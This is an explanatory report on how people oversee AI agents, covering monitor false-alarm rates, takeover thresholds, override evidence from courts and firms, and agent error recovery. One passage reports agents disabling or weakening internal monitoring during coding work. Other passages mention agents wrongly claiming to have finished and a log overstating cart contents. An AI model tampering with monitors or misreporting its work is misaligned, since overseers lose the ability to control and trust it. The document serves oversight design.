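Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they, too, start supervising before the agent acts, by setting controls and planning with it. They then monitor the agent as it works and review the result.

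People who only monitor an agent become less ready to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this point to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The paper reviews studies that link long use of automation to reduced vigilance and a weaker ability to spot abnormalities. It recommends that organisations rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. It is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns older kinds of automation.

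*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The participants knew those tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

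Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would never show this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they failed to recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In two other cases, they fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code directly.

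Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Those who rated their Python skills higher tended to do better, but those with more experience of AI agents didn't. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the gain, and the exact percentages won't carry over to other work because the tasks were short and the faults were seeded.

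Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. On a task comparing the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

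The payments agent should therefore name the risk and the evidence when it requests approval for a $12,000 repair, rather than simply asking whether the repair looks right. For example, it could ask the approver to compare the new account number with the supplier's record. The approver should understand payments, even if they have never used an agent, and should later learn which of their decisions were wrong.

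### When most alarms are false

An automatic check can spare people from reviewing every action, but somebody may still have to respond to its alarms. When dangerous actions are rare, most of those alarms are false even if the check is accurate.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous (both figures are invented). The check catches 89% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did in the experiment. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, close to the 0.4% Anthropic measured for the early version.

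Real alarms: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

The check raises about 509 alarms, of which about 9, or one in 57, are real. A person who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so people learn on the job to dismiss alarms.

If reviewers treat the alarms as Anthropic's testers treated permission prompts, they will stop 13.6% of the nine dangerous actions, or about one. At the testers' late-session rate of 5%, they will probably stop none. Real reviewers should do better, because an alarm, unlike an ordinary prompt, gives them a reason to be suspicious. Still, a check that catches 89% of dangerous actions protects the company only if reviewers stop the actions it flags.

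One real alarm may not keep reviewers alert for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best. But with 56 false alarms for each real one, reviewers would usually see many uneventful cases between real alarms.

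*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. Beyond some point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe, because the extra requests use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. The result comes from applying this model to scored actions, and nobody has yet confirmed it with human reviewers.

Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching the last few dangerous actions:

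| Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.5% | 509 | 9 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 510 | 10 | 2% |
| 89% | 0.05% | 59 | 9 | 15% |

The company could also cut the alarms to 59 by exempting 90,000 actions that can do no harm, such as reading a record. This works only if the exempt actions really are harmless, and the file edits in *Measuring the Permission Gate* show how that assumption can fail. Fewer alarms also take up less staff time.

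Claude Code deals with the problem by not sending most blocks to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to having a person approve each action. Scattered false alarms would rarely cause this. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.5% of actions at random, the chance that a given three actions in a row were all blocked would be about one in eight million, and twenty blocks would take 4,000 actions on average. Three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier keeps blocking the same harmless step, and a person should look in either case.

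Only blocked actions count toward the fallback, so dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't trigger it. The person who takes over the approvals may also know little about what the agent has been doing. In the early version, if Claude Code was running without an interface for asking a person, it shut down instead, which could leave the work in an unsafe state.

A person should also step in when a monitor stops raising alarms, because the agent may have tampered with it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during coding work. To check that a monitor still works, a company can regularly submit a harmless test action that should always raise an alarm, and call a person if it doesn't.

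The company can test its approvers in a similar way. Somebody adds a fake repair with the wrong account number to the approval queue, after making sure no money can leave. If the approvers approve it, the company should send them fewer requests or give them more time for each one.

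## Comparing a takeover with letting the agent continue

When a trigger calls a person, they still have to decide whether taking over is worth it. A takeover uses working time and delays the task, and the person may make the very mistake they stepped in to prevent. For a single task that an agent is partway through, four quantities are enough to compare the options:

- q is the chance that the agent causes a loss if it continues.
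- L is the size of that loss.
- h is the chance that the person causes the same loss after taking over.
- k is the cost of the takeover in labour and delay.

### The rule for one case

If the agent continues, the expected cost is q × L. If the person takes over, it is h × L, plus k. Taking over is cheaper when

qL > hL + k

Dividing both sides by L gives

q > h + k/L

The takeover threshold is therefore h + k/L. The h term accounts for the chance that the person fails too, and k/L accounts for the cost of their time, which matters less as the possible loss grows.

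Suppose a takeover costs $100 ($80 for an hour's work and $20 for the delay), and the person has a 0.5% chance of causing the loss. All figures are invented.

| Possible loss (L) | Labour and delay as a share of the loss (k/L) | Takeover threshold (h + k/L) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | 100.5%, so never take over |
| $500 | 20% | 20.5% |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

If the agent has a 5% chance of failing and $20,000 is at stake, letting it continue costs $1,000 on average and taking over costs $200. With $500 at stake, letting it continue costs $25 and taking over costs $102.50. Taking over is worthwhile only in the first case, even though the agent is equally likely to fail in both.

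The threshold never falls below h, so a person who is as likely as the agent to cause the loss has no reason to take over, however large that loss could be.

People can easily put the wrong things into the formula. q is the chance of a loss, which is lower than the chance of a mistake if the agent sometimes recovers. An agent that errs in 10% of cases but corrects three-quarters of its errors in time has a q of 2.5%. k covers only what the takeover adds. It excludes the standby cost, which belongs in the yearly totals, and whatever the agent has already spent, which is gone either way. If someone would have to redo the job after the agent failed, the cost of that labour belongs in L.

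By the same rule, it can be sensible to respond to alarms that are nearly always false. In the earlier invented example, an automatic check raised 509 alarms, of which about one in 57 was real, so q after an alarm is about 1.8%. If each real alarm would lead to a $20,000 loss, that is above the 1% threshold. Taking over every time would cost $50,900 in labour and delay and another $50,900 in expected human errors, but would avoid about $178,000 in losses. If each loss were $500 instead, the company would do better to ignore every alarm. A quick check before taking over may be cheaper still, so the company also has to decide when to take over.

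### Where the rule comes from

Engineers building pattern-recognition machines faced the same choice decades ago. A machine that reads handwritten digits can either name the digit or reject the image and leave it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for when to reject. The machine estimates how likely each possible answer is, and rejects the image if none is likely enough.

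Suppose a wrong answer costs L and rejecting an image costs r. If the machine's best answer has probability q of being wrong, naming the digit costs qL on average, so the machine should reject the image when q exceeds r/L. If its probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. The takeover rule is the same, except that r becomes hL + k, the full cost of passing the case to a person, where h is the chance that the person is wrong and k is the cost of paying them.

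Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how rejections change with the threshold. Suppose a company raises its takeover threshold from 1% to 2%, and its agents then handle another 1,000 cases a month alone (invented figures). If the company's estimates of q are right, each of those cases has a failure chance between 1% and 2%, so it can predict 10 to 20 more failures a month.

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the mathematics of expected utility to software that acts for its user. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read email in Outlook and helped people schedule meetings. A classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then had to weigh four outcomes, because it could act or wait, and the user might or might not want the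 help. Acting and waiting are equally good when

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

where u is the value of each outcome to the user. The p that solves this equation is a threshold, and above it the software should act.

To apply this to takeovers, let "act" mean taking over and let "wanted" mean that the agent would fail if left alone. Waiting is worth −L if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. Taking over is worth −(hL + k) in both cases. The equation becomes

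−(hL + k) = −pL

so p = h + k/L, as before. The roles are reversed, since Horvitz was asking when software should interrupt a person.

LookOut's third option was to ask the user, which it did when the probability was too high to ignore but too low to act on. Horvitz also wanted designers to limit the harm from wrong guesses. If the user ignored LookOut's question, it disappeared by itself, and even a wrong guess about a meeting tended to open the calendar near the right date. A company can likewise limit the harm from mistaken takeovers by making it easy to return the task to the agent. This lowers k, so it becomes reasonable to step in earlier.

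### Where the rule is hard to apply

An owner rarely knows q exactly, but because expected cost rises in proportion to q, the average of its possible values is the right figure to use. The 95% upper bounds from the tests are more cautious. A simple estimate of the average, from Laplace's rule of succession, is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, assuming that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

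The company that repairs rejected payments had 300 clean tests on account-number formats and 60 on branch codes, which gives average estimates of 0.33% and 1.6% for the agent's error rates. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to repair a payment, at a cost of $20, and a misdirected payment of $3,200 is lost entirely. With h at 0.5%, the threshold is 0.5% + 20/3,200, or about 1.1%. The agent should keep repairing account numbers, and a person should repair branch codes unless a three-minute approval would catch most of the agent's mistakes for less.

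None of this works for payments outside the design envelope, such as those from a second bank, because any number for q would be a guess. The company can still calculate how much testing it would need to show that q is below the threshold. With $500 at stake, the threshold is 20.5%, and 14 independent, error-free trials would put the 95% upper bound on q below it. Somebody could run those in an afternoon. With $20,000 at stake, the threshold is 1%, and the company would need about 300 such trials. If its staff understand the second bank's codes, the company should have a person do the work in the $20,000 case until it has run the tests.

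Even inside the envelope, errors in the estimates matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An owner could set a separate threshold for each type of task. If the company finds that it keeps underestimating the agent's failures on branch codes, it can lower the threshold for those codes alone.

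L can also be hard to bound. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall two well-known failures of unsupervised pricing software. In one, algorithms that tracked competitors' prices listed a textbook at $23 million. In the other, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Before the second failure, a vendor estimating L might have considered only the loss from one underpriced product.

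Still, an owner doesn't need a precise figure for a very large loss. With k at $100, raising L from $1 million to $10 million lowers the threshold only from 0.51% to 0.501%. The cost of labour then barely affects the decision, which depends on whether q is higher than h. That is hard to establish when both are small. Showing that q is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean trials, and estimating h takes evidence too. Limits on amounts and rates help because they cap L in advance.

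The rule can also mislead an owner who couldn't survive the loss, because it compares average costs and so suits losses that an owner can absorb repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 1.5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, and taking over means closing a service for a day at a cost of $30,000. With h at 0.5%, letting the agent continue costs $30,000 on average and taking over costs $40,000, so under the rule the agent should continue. But if losing $2 million would bankrupt the company, the owner might reasonably pay $30,000 to cut the chance of bankruptcy from 1.5% to 0.5%.

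Some duties can't be traded off against other benefits. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert group set up by the European Commission, which says that human oversight "helps ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy". If a company has promised customers that a person will decide their complaints, it can't break that promise whenever the calculation favours the agent. A duty like this belongs in the design envelope, with a trigger that always calls a person. The owner can then use the rule for the remaining cases.

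### How often people make things worse

The 0.5% used for h so far is invented and may be too low, because people tend to assume that a competent person who steps in will get it right. If h is really 5%, the threshold for a $20,000 loss rises from 1% to 5.5%. Raising the cost of the takeover from $100 to $1,000, with h still at 0.5%, would increase the threshold by the same amount.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from people who override automated decisions at work. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendations for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where the algorithm recommended release,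 54% where it recommended detention, and 18% overall.

As with needless takeovers, it is hard to check whether the judges were right, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the results of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so a lenient judge didn't look worse just for releasing more people.

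The overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The judges were experienced and could see the algorithm's recommendation, but they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so most had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report.

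Research on hiring supports the same conclusion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. But managers often made exceptions, hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed 6–7% less time.

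Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the managers had seen something the test had missed. Managers sometimes passed over a well-rated applicant and hired them in a later month. The greens who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows stayed about 12% longer. In the firms that measured productivity, the people hired as exceptions weren't noticeably more productive either.

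This evidence is weaker than the bail study because nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose best applicants turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. But the pattern held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

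The two experiments that Huelden and colleagues ran at Zalando, the European online fashion retailer, gave results more favourable to human intervention. Algorithms set prices there by default, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override them with a discount. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It blocked only the human price changes that a predictive measure had marked as likely to do poorly, and this raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every human price change in the treated group. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits, although the changes that the measure had rated highly increased profits.

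Zalando had little to gain from removing all overrides, but it could gain by stopping the bad ones. Three of the four researchers work for Zalando, though the results don't obviously flatter the company. One reason for the bad overrides is that managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one in each. A manager who understood demand in one country could therefore do damage in the others. Similarly, someone who takes over an agent's work to fix the part they understand can damage the rest.

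People also step in for bad reasons. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate bail judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk. Their accuracy didn't detectably improve. Supervisors could easily react in a similar way the week after an agent deletes the wrong files, taking over more often even though the incident may not be evidence about the agent they are now supervising.

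Blame may also affect when people step in. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Presumably, releasing someone who later offends is safer for the judge if an algorithm recommended it. Supervisors of agents face personal consequences too. If a missed failure could end their career but nobody counts needless takeovers, they will step in well below the company's threshold. They may wait too long if they can always say that the agent passed its checks.

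### What this means for h

All these studies concern overrides rather than takeovers, so none of them gives an h that an owner could put into the formula. Someone who takes over has to do the work as well as choose when to step in. They also have to pick the work up halfway through, and errors just after a handover are a separate problem.

Laboratory research covers a wider range of tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person to a good system often lowered performance. The combination could still beat the weaker of the two, so the result doesn't mean that AI made people worse at their jobs. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work,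 combinations were more promising for creating content and for tasks at which people outperform the AI alone.

Most of those experiments predate the agents that companies use now. Another problem, suggested by evidence from 2026, is that people may fail on the same cases as the agent. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code unresolved. They were checking and correcting the agent's work, so this 60% failure rate probably overstates how often people would fail if they took over and did the work afresh. But a person who takes over and starts from the agent's files and assumptions is in much the same position as those participants.

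The simple rule uses one h for every case. To allow for shared failures, let h₁ be the person's chance of failing where the agent would have failed, and h₀ their chance where the agent would have succeeded. The person's overall chance of failing is then qh₁ + (1 − q)h₀, and taking over is cheaper when

qL > [qh₁ + (1 − q)h₀]L + k

Dividing by L and collecting the terms in q gives

q > (h₀ + k/L) / (1 − h₁ + h₀)

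If h₁ and h₀ are equal, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the original rule. With h₀ at 0.5%, h₁ at 60% and k at $100, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2.5% for a $20,000 loss, and from 20.5% to about 51% for a $500 loss. The thresholds rise because the person rescues only about 40% of the tasks that would have failed, so each takeover prevents less than half as much loss as under the original rule.

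An owner can therefore also make takeovers worthwhile by lowering h₁. Reducing it from 60% to 20% would bring the $20,000 threshold down to about 1.2%. To reduce it, the person might work from the original request and the supplier's records instead of the agent's summary, or use a different method from the one the agent tried.

### When people know something the system doesn't

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. They had about as many years of experience. The main difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

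All the judges had access to information that the algorithm lacked, but the more accurate ones seem to have chosen more useful information. In a survey, they attached greater importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

The other studies fit this explanation reasonably well. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to customers may know more about it than the data can show. Zalando's category managers follow fashion trends that are hard to encode for an algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to skilled or complex work, and they cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognized quality not captured by CVs and other quantitative measures.

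A person who wants to take over should therefore be able to say what they know that the agent doesn't. For example, they would have a good reason to step in if the supplier had told them on the phone that it hasn't changed banks. If they only feel that the payment looks odd, they have reason to find out more. The company can record these reasons and later check which kinds led to better results, much as Zalando's measure identified the better price changes. It would need to exempt emergencies, where the damage could be done before someone finishes writing down a reason.

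It isn't clear how far these findings apply to cases a system wasn't designed for. The bail algorithm's developers had tested it on defendants from the same jurisdiction and updated it several times, and the hiring test was designed to predict performance in that particular job. People who override such systems do so on the cases where the systems perform best. The findings therefore don't show that people should also leave an agent alone when it has to handle a bank, a language or a type of request that nobody tested it on.

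Suppose a person has a 10% chance of mishandling an unfamiliar payment. That person should leave familiar payments to the agent, which fails on 1% of them. If the agent would fail on 40% of unfamiliar payments, the person should take over those, because with $20,000 at stake a takeover is worthwhile once the agent's chance of failure exceeds 10.5%. But the person's own chance of failure, h, can also rise outside the envelope. Staff who have dealt with only one bank may have as much trouble with a second bank's codes as the agent does, so the company needs someone who knows the second bank or can at least call it.

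In the car parts experiment, overrides went from harmful to helpful for growing products, which are perhaps the closest these studies come to cases at the edge of an envelope. But the experiment covered only one retailer, and a new product is a much milder departure than a supplier's message asking for payment to a new account. For now, the main reasons to call a person for cases outside the envelope are that the agent lacks evidence there and that the person can get information the agent can't.

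A company can measure its own h instead of borrowing one from bail courts. It already has 960 past rejections with known repairs, which it can give to its staff as well as to the agent. Showing that one person's failure rate is below 0.5% would again take about 600 repairs without a failure. At 15 minutes each, that is 150 hours and $12,000, which is a lot for one person. Pooling several people's results would be cheaper, but it would hide differences between them like those between the judges.

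The company can also check whether its takeovers were necessary by letting a copy of the agent finish the task in a test environment, with no access to real payments, and comparing the result with the person's. This wouldn't work for every task, because a copy can't receive a real reply from a supplier. But if the copy succeeds in 97 of 100 takeovers (an invented figure), q is about 3% in the cases that trigger a takeover. That is high enough to justify taking over when $20,000 is at stake, but far too low when the loss would be $500.

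## After an error, whether to wait, check or step in

An agent searching for flights on Delta's website typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it had reopened Delta's site to resume the search. A person who took over as soon as the error appeared would have fixed something the agent was about to fix itself. The takeover threshold applies to the chance of a loss, so a person who sees an error also has to judge whether the agent will correct it in time.

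### How often agents correct themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, including the flight search. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. For each error, the paper records where it began, where the agent noticed it (if that was visible) and whether the agent later removed it without outside help.

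The agents recovered from 725 of the errors. In desktop tasks, which included editing documents and using a browser, they recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. In web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201, or 32.8%. Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest recovery took 78 steps.

The gap between desktop and web tasks may be due more to the models than to the tasks, because GPT-5 did all the web tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did the desktop ones. All four are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, which may recover more often. On desktop tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

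Most recoveries come early, so a supervisor can learn a lot from a short wait. Of 100 errors in desktop tasks, the agent will recover from about 55, half of them within two steps. After two steps, about 73 errors are still open and the agent will recover from about 27 of them, so the chance of recovery from an open error has dropped from 55% to about 38%. In web tasks, it drops from 33% to about 20% after three steps.

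A long run is also a sign that the agent may be failing. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a paper on the agent of the same name, reports that successful runs on one set of browsing tasks took a median of 114 seconds, while unsuccessful runs took 237.

Agents that correct only some of their errors often still fail the task. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, since both are more likely on easy tasks. But seeing an agent fix one mistake is not a good reason for a supervisor to feel reassured if another remains uncorrected.

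### Predicting which errors will last

Duan and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It uses the task's goal and up to five recent steps, and combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's assessment of the current one. They compared it with several alternatives, including simply asking a language model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors in desktop tasks, so about 34 of every 100 lasted. The predictor identified 64% of the lasting errors, and 72% of its warnings were right. For 100 errors, that gives:

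| When a person steps in | Interventions | Lasting errors caught | Lasting errors missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every error | 100 | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| When the predictor expects the error to last | 30 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| When a language model expects it to last | 27 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 |

The predictor avoids 70 interventions but misses 12 lasting errors. It catches only about three more than simply asking a language model would, and even that advantage is uncertain. The test contained 238 errors from three models, of which only 63 were Sonnet 4.5's, judging by the reported percentages.

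Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what a lasting error costs. Suppose a takeover costs $100 and the person has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss as large as a lasting error would (invented figures). The prediction then changes the decision only if a lasting error costs between about $140 and $590. Above that range, the person should step in after every error, because about 17% of errors last even when the predictor forecasts recovery. Below it, stepping in isn't worthwhile even after a warning.

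The predictor also has an advantage over a supervisor. Duan and colleagues studied the whole record and gave the predictor the step that contained the error. In real use, somebody or something has to notice the error first.

The saving also applies only while the error is reversible. In these records, an agent recovered by undoing the mistake or finding another way to reach the goal. It can delete "SEA" from the address bar, but it can't get back money that a stranger has already withdrawn. If an error is about to become permanent, a person who waits will have to accept the loss if the agent doesn't correct itself in time.

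While there is still time, watching what the agent does next is better than predicting whether it will recover. Suppose the payments agent enters the wrong account number, and the payment will leave in 60 minutes. If a person needs 15 minutes to find and cancel it, they can wait up to 45 minutes, and they lose little by giving the agent a few more steps. If the error is still there at 45 minutes, they have to act even if the predictor expects a recovery, because the expected loss on a $3,200 payment is 17%, or $544, and cancelling it costs far less.

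### When stepping in makes things worse

Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any runs, so their figures can't show how many lasting errors an intervention would have fixed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did intervene, though with software instead of a person. They trained a small language model to estimate, while an agent worked, how likely the agent was to fail its task. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the estimated chance of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

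These interventions didn't raise the success rate of any of three agents on a question-answering test or on a set of general assistant tasks. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly when left alone and at most 38.5% with interventions. Interventions barely affected the agent built on GLM-4.7. The only statistically significant improvement came in a simulated household where the agents nearly always failed. Interventions there raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

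An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 household tasks, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If the same agent failed only half the time, with r and d unchanged, interventions would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

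A takeover avoids part of this problem because the agent doesn't have to interpret a correction halfway through, so the result applies more directly to overrides and advice to the agent. A company that plans to rely on either can run a similar pilot, giving the agent the same 50 tasks with and without interventions. People may give better advice than a generic warning, so the pilot should use the people and instructions the company intends to use later.

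*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses 6,923 labelled actions as examples for a monitor of coding agents. Some are imperfect actions that the monitor should allow because the agent is already recovering. In failed runs, the points that call for intervention include those where an error begins to spread, where the agent overlooks decisive evidence, and where someone could stop it from wrongly claiming to have finished.

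### When one error leads to another

The main argument against waiting is that an error can spread. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown where it was. About three minutes later, the agent reported that part of the project's setup was missing, although that part was in a file it had inspected. Each mistake might look minor, but an agent can go on to make changes based on a false belief about the project.

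Yan and colleagues distinguish action errors, such as trying to open a file in the wrong place, from state errors, which are false beliefs or statements about the project. They model the rate of each type with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the chance of more events. The rate of errors of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(e) + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e)

Here μᵢ is the background rate, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong before. The sums run over both types of past error, j, and the times s when they occurred. The function φᵢⱼ is the amount that a past error of type j still adds to the rate of type i errors, and this amount shrinks over time. The variable e is the effort someone puts into checking and, by assumption, more checking never increases either term.

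In the simulation, the two types of error together have a background rate of 0.6 errors per unit of time. If nobody is checking, one error adds about 0.5, which nearly doubles the rate to 1.1. If no more errors follow, this increase shrinks to about 0.1 after one unit of time. With checking effort at 80% of its maximum, the error would add only 0.1 at the start, but the background rate would still be 0.6.

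To see whether real errors cluster like this, Yan and colleagues compared a statistical model that uses earlier errors to predict later ones with a version that doesn't. They fitted both to coding sessions from five software projects and tested them on 78 other sessions containing 52 errors. The version that uses earlier errors gave the actual timing of the errors a likelihood about 1.2 times higher per error (90% interval about 1.06 to 1.4). Using earlier errors also improved predictions on a second dataset, in which agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions.

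The evidence is still limited. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed another error in the same session. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already examined the data and because the error labels are provisional. In an earlier test on 26 of the sessions, the improvement in timing was small enough to be due to chance.

Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard stretch of work could produce several errors independently. Either way, a recent error is a reason to watch more closely. But if the errors come from a hard task, correcting the first won't prevent the second, and a person may have to do the hard part.

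This evidence is consistent with agents often recovering on their own. Duan and colleagues looked at errors that began after an agent had recovered from an earlier one in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0% of these later errors when they were the same type as the earlier one, but from only 47.5% when they were a different type. The agents may have learned from the first error, or some types may be easier to correct. A supervisor can therefore be more patient when an agent repeats a mistake it has already fixed than when it makes a new kind of mistake.

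### Switching between the agent and a person

Yan and colleagues use their model to study who should be in control as errors appear and disappear. In autonomous work, the agent chooses the actions with almost no checking. In human work, a person directs the project with AI assistance and decides how much to check. Human work costs more but produces fewer errors, and each switch between the two adds a cost.

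The researchers trained a program by trial and error on simulated projects to decide how to act, how much to check and how urgently to switch control. Its score, in arbitrary units where higher is better, rewarded progress and final quality and penalised operating costs, switches and instability. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When a person started in control, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout.

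The advantage depended on tracking when errors had happened. A version that tracked how many errors had occurred but not how recent they were scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than never handing over to the agent.

The amount of human work changed greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumption varied (agent in control at the start) | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of clustering: 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times baseline | 0.9% human time | 46.4% | 73.6% |
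| Fixed cost of human work: 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times baseline | 76.0% human time | 46.4% | 13.7% |

If errors hardly affect each other, a person has little reason to stay in control after one. If each error makes several others more likely, the person can prevent some of them by checking. The program allows more errors as human work becomes more expensive, with the average rising from 5.1 per project at the lowest cost to 6.2 at the highest.

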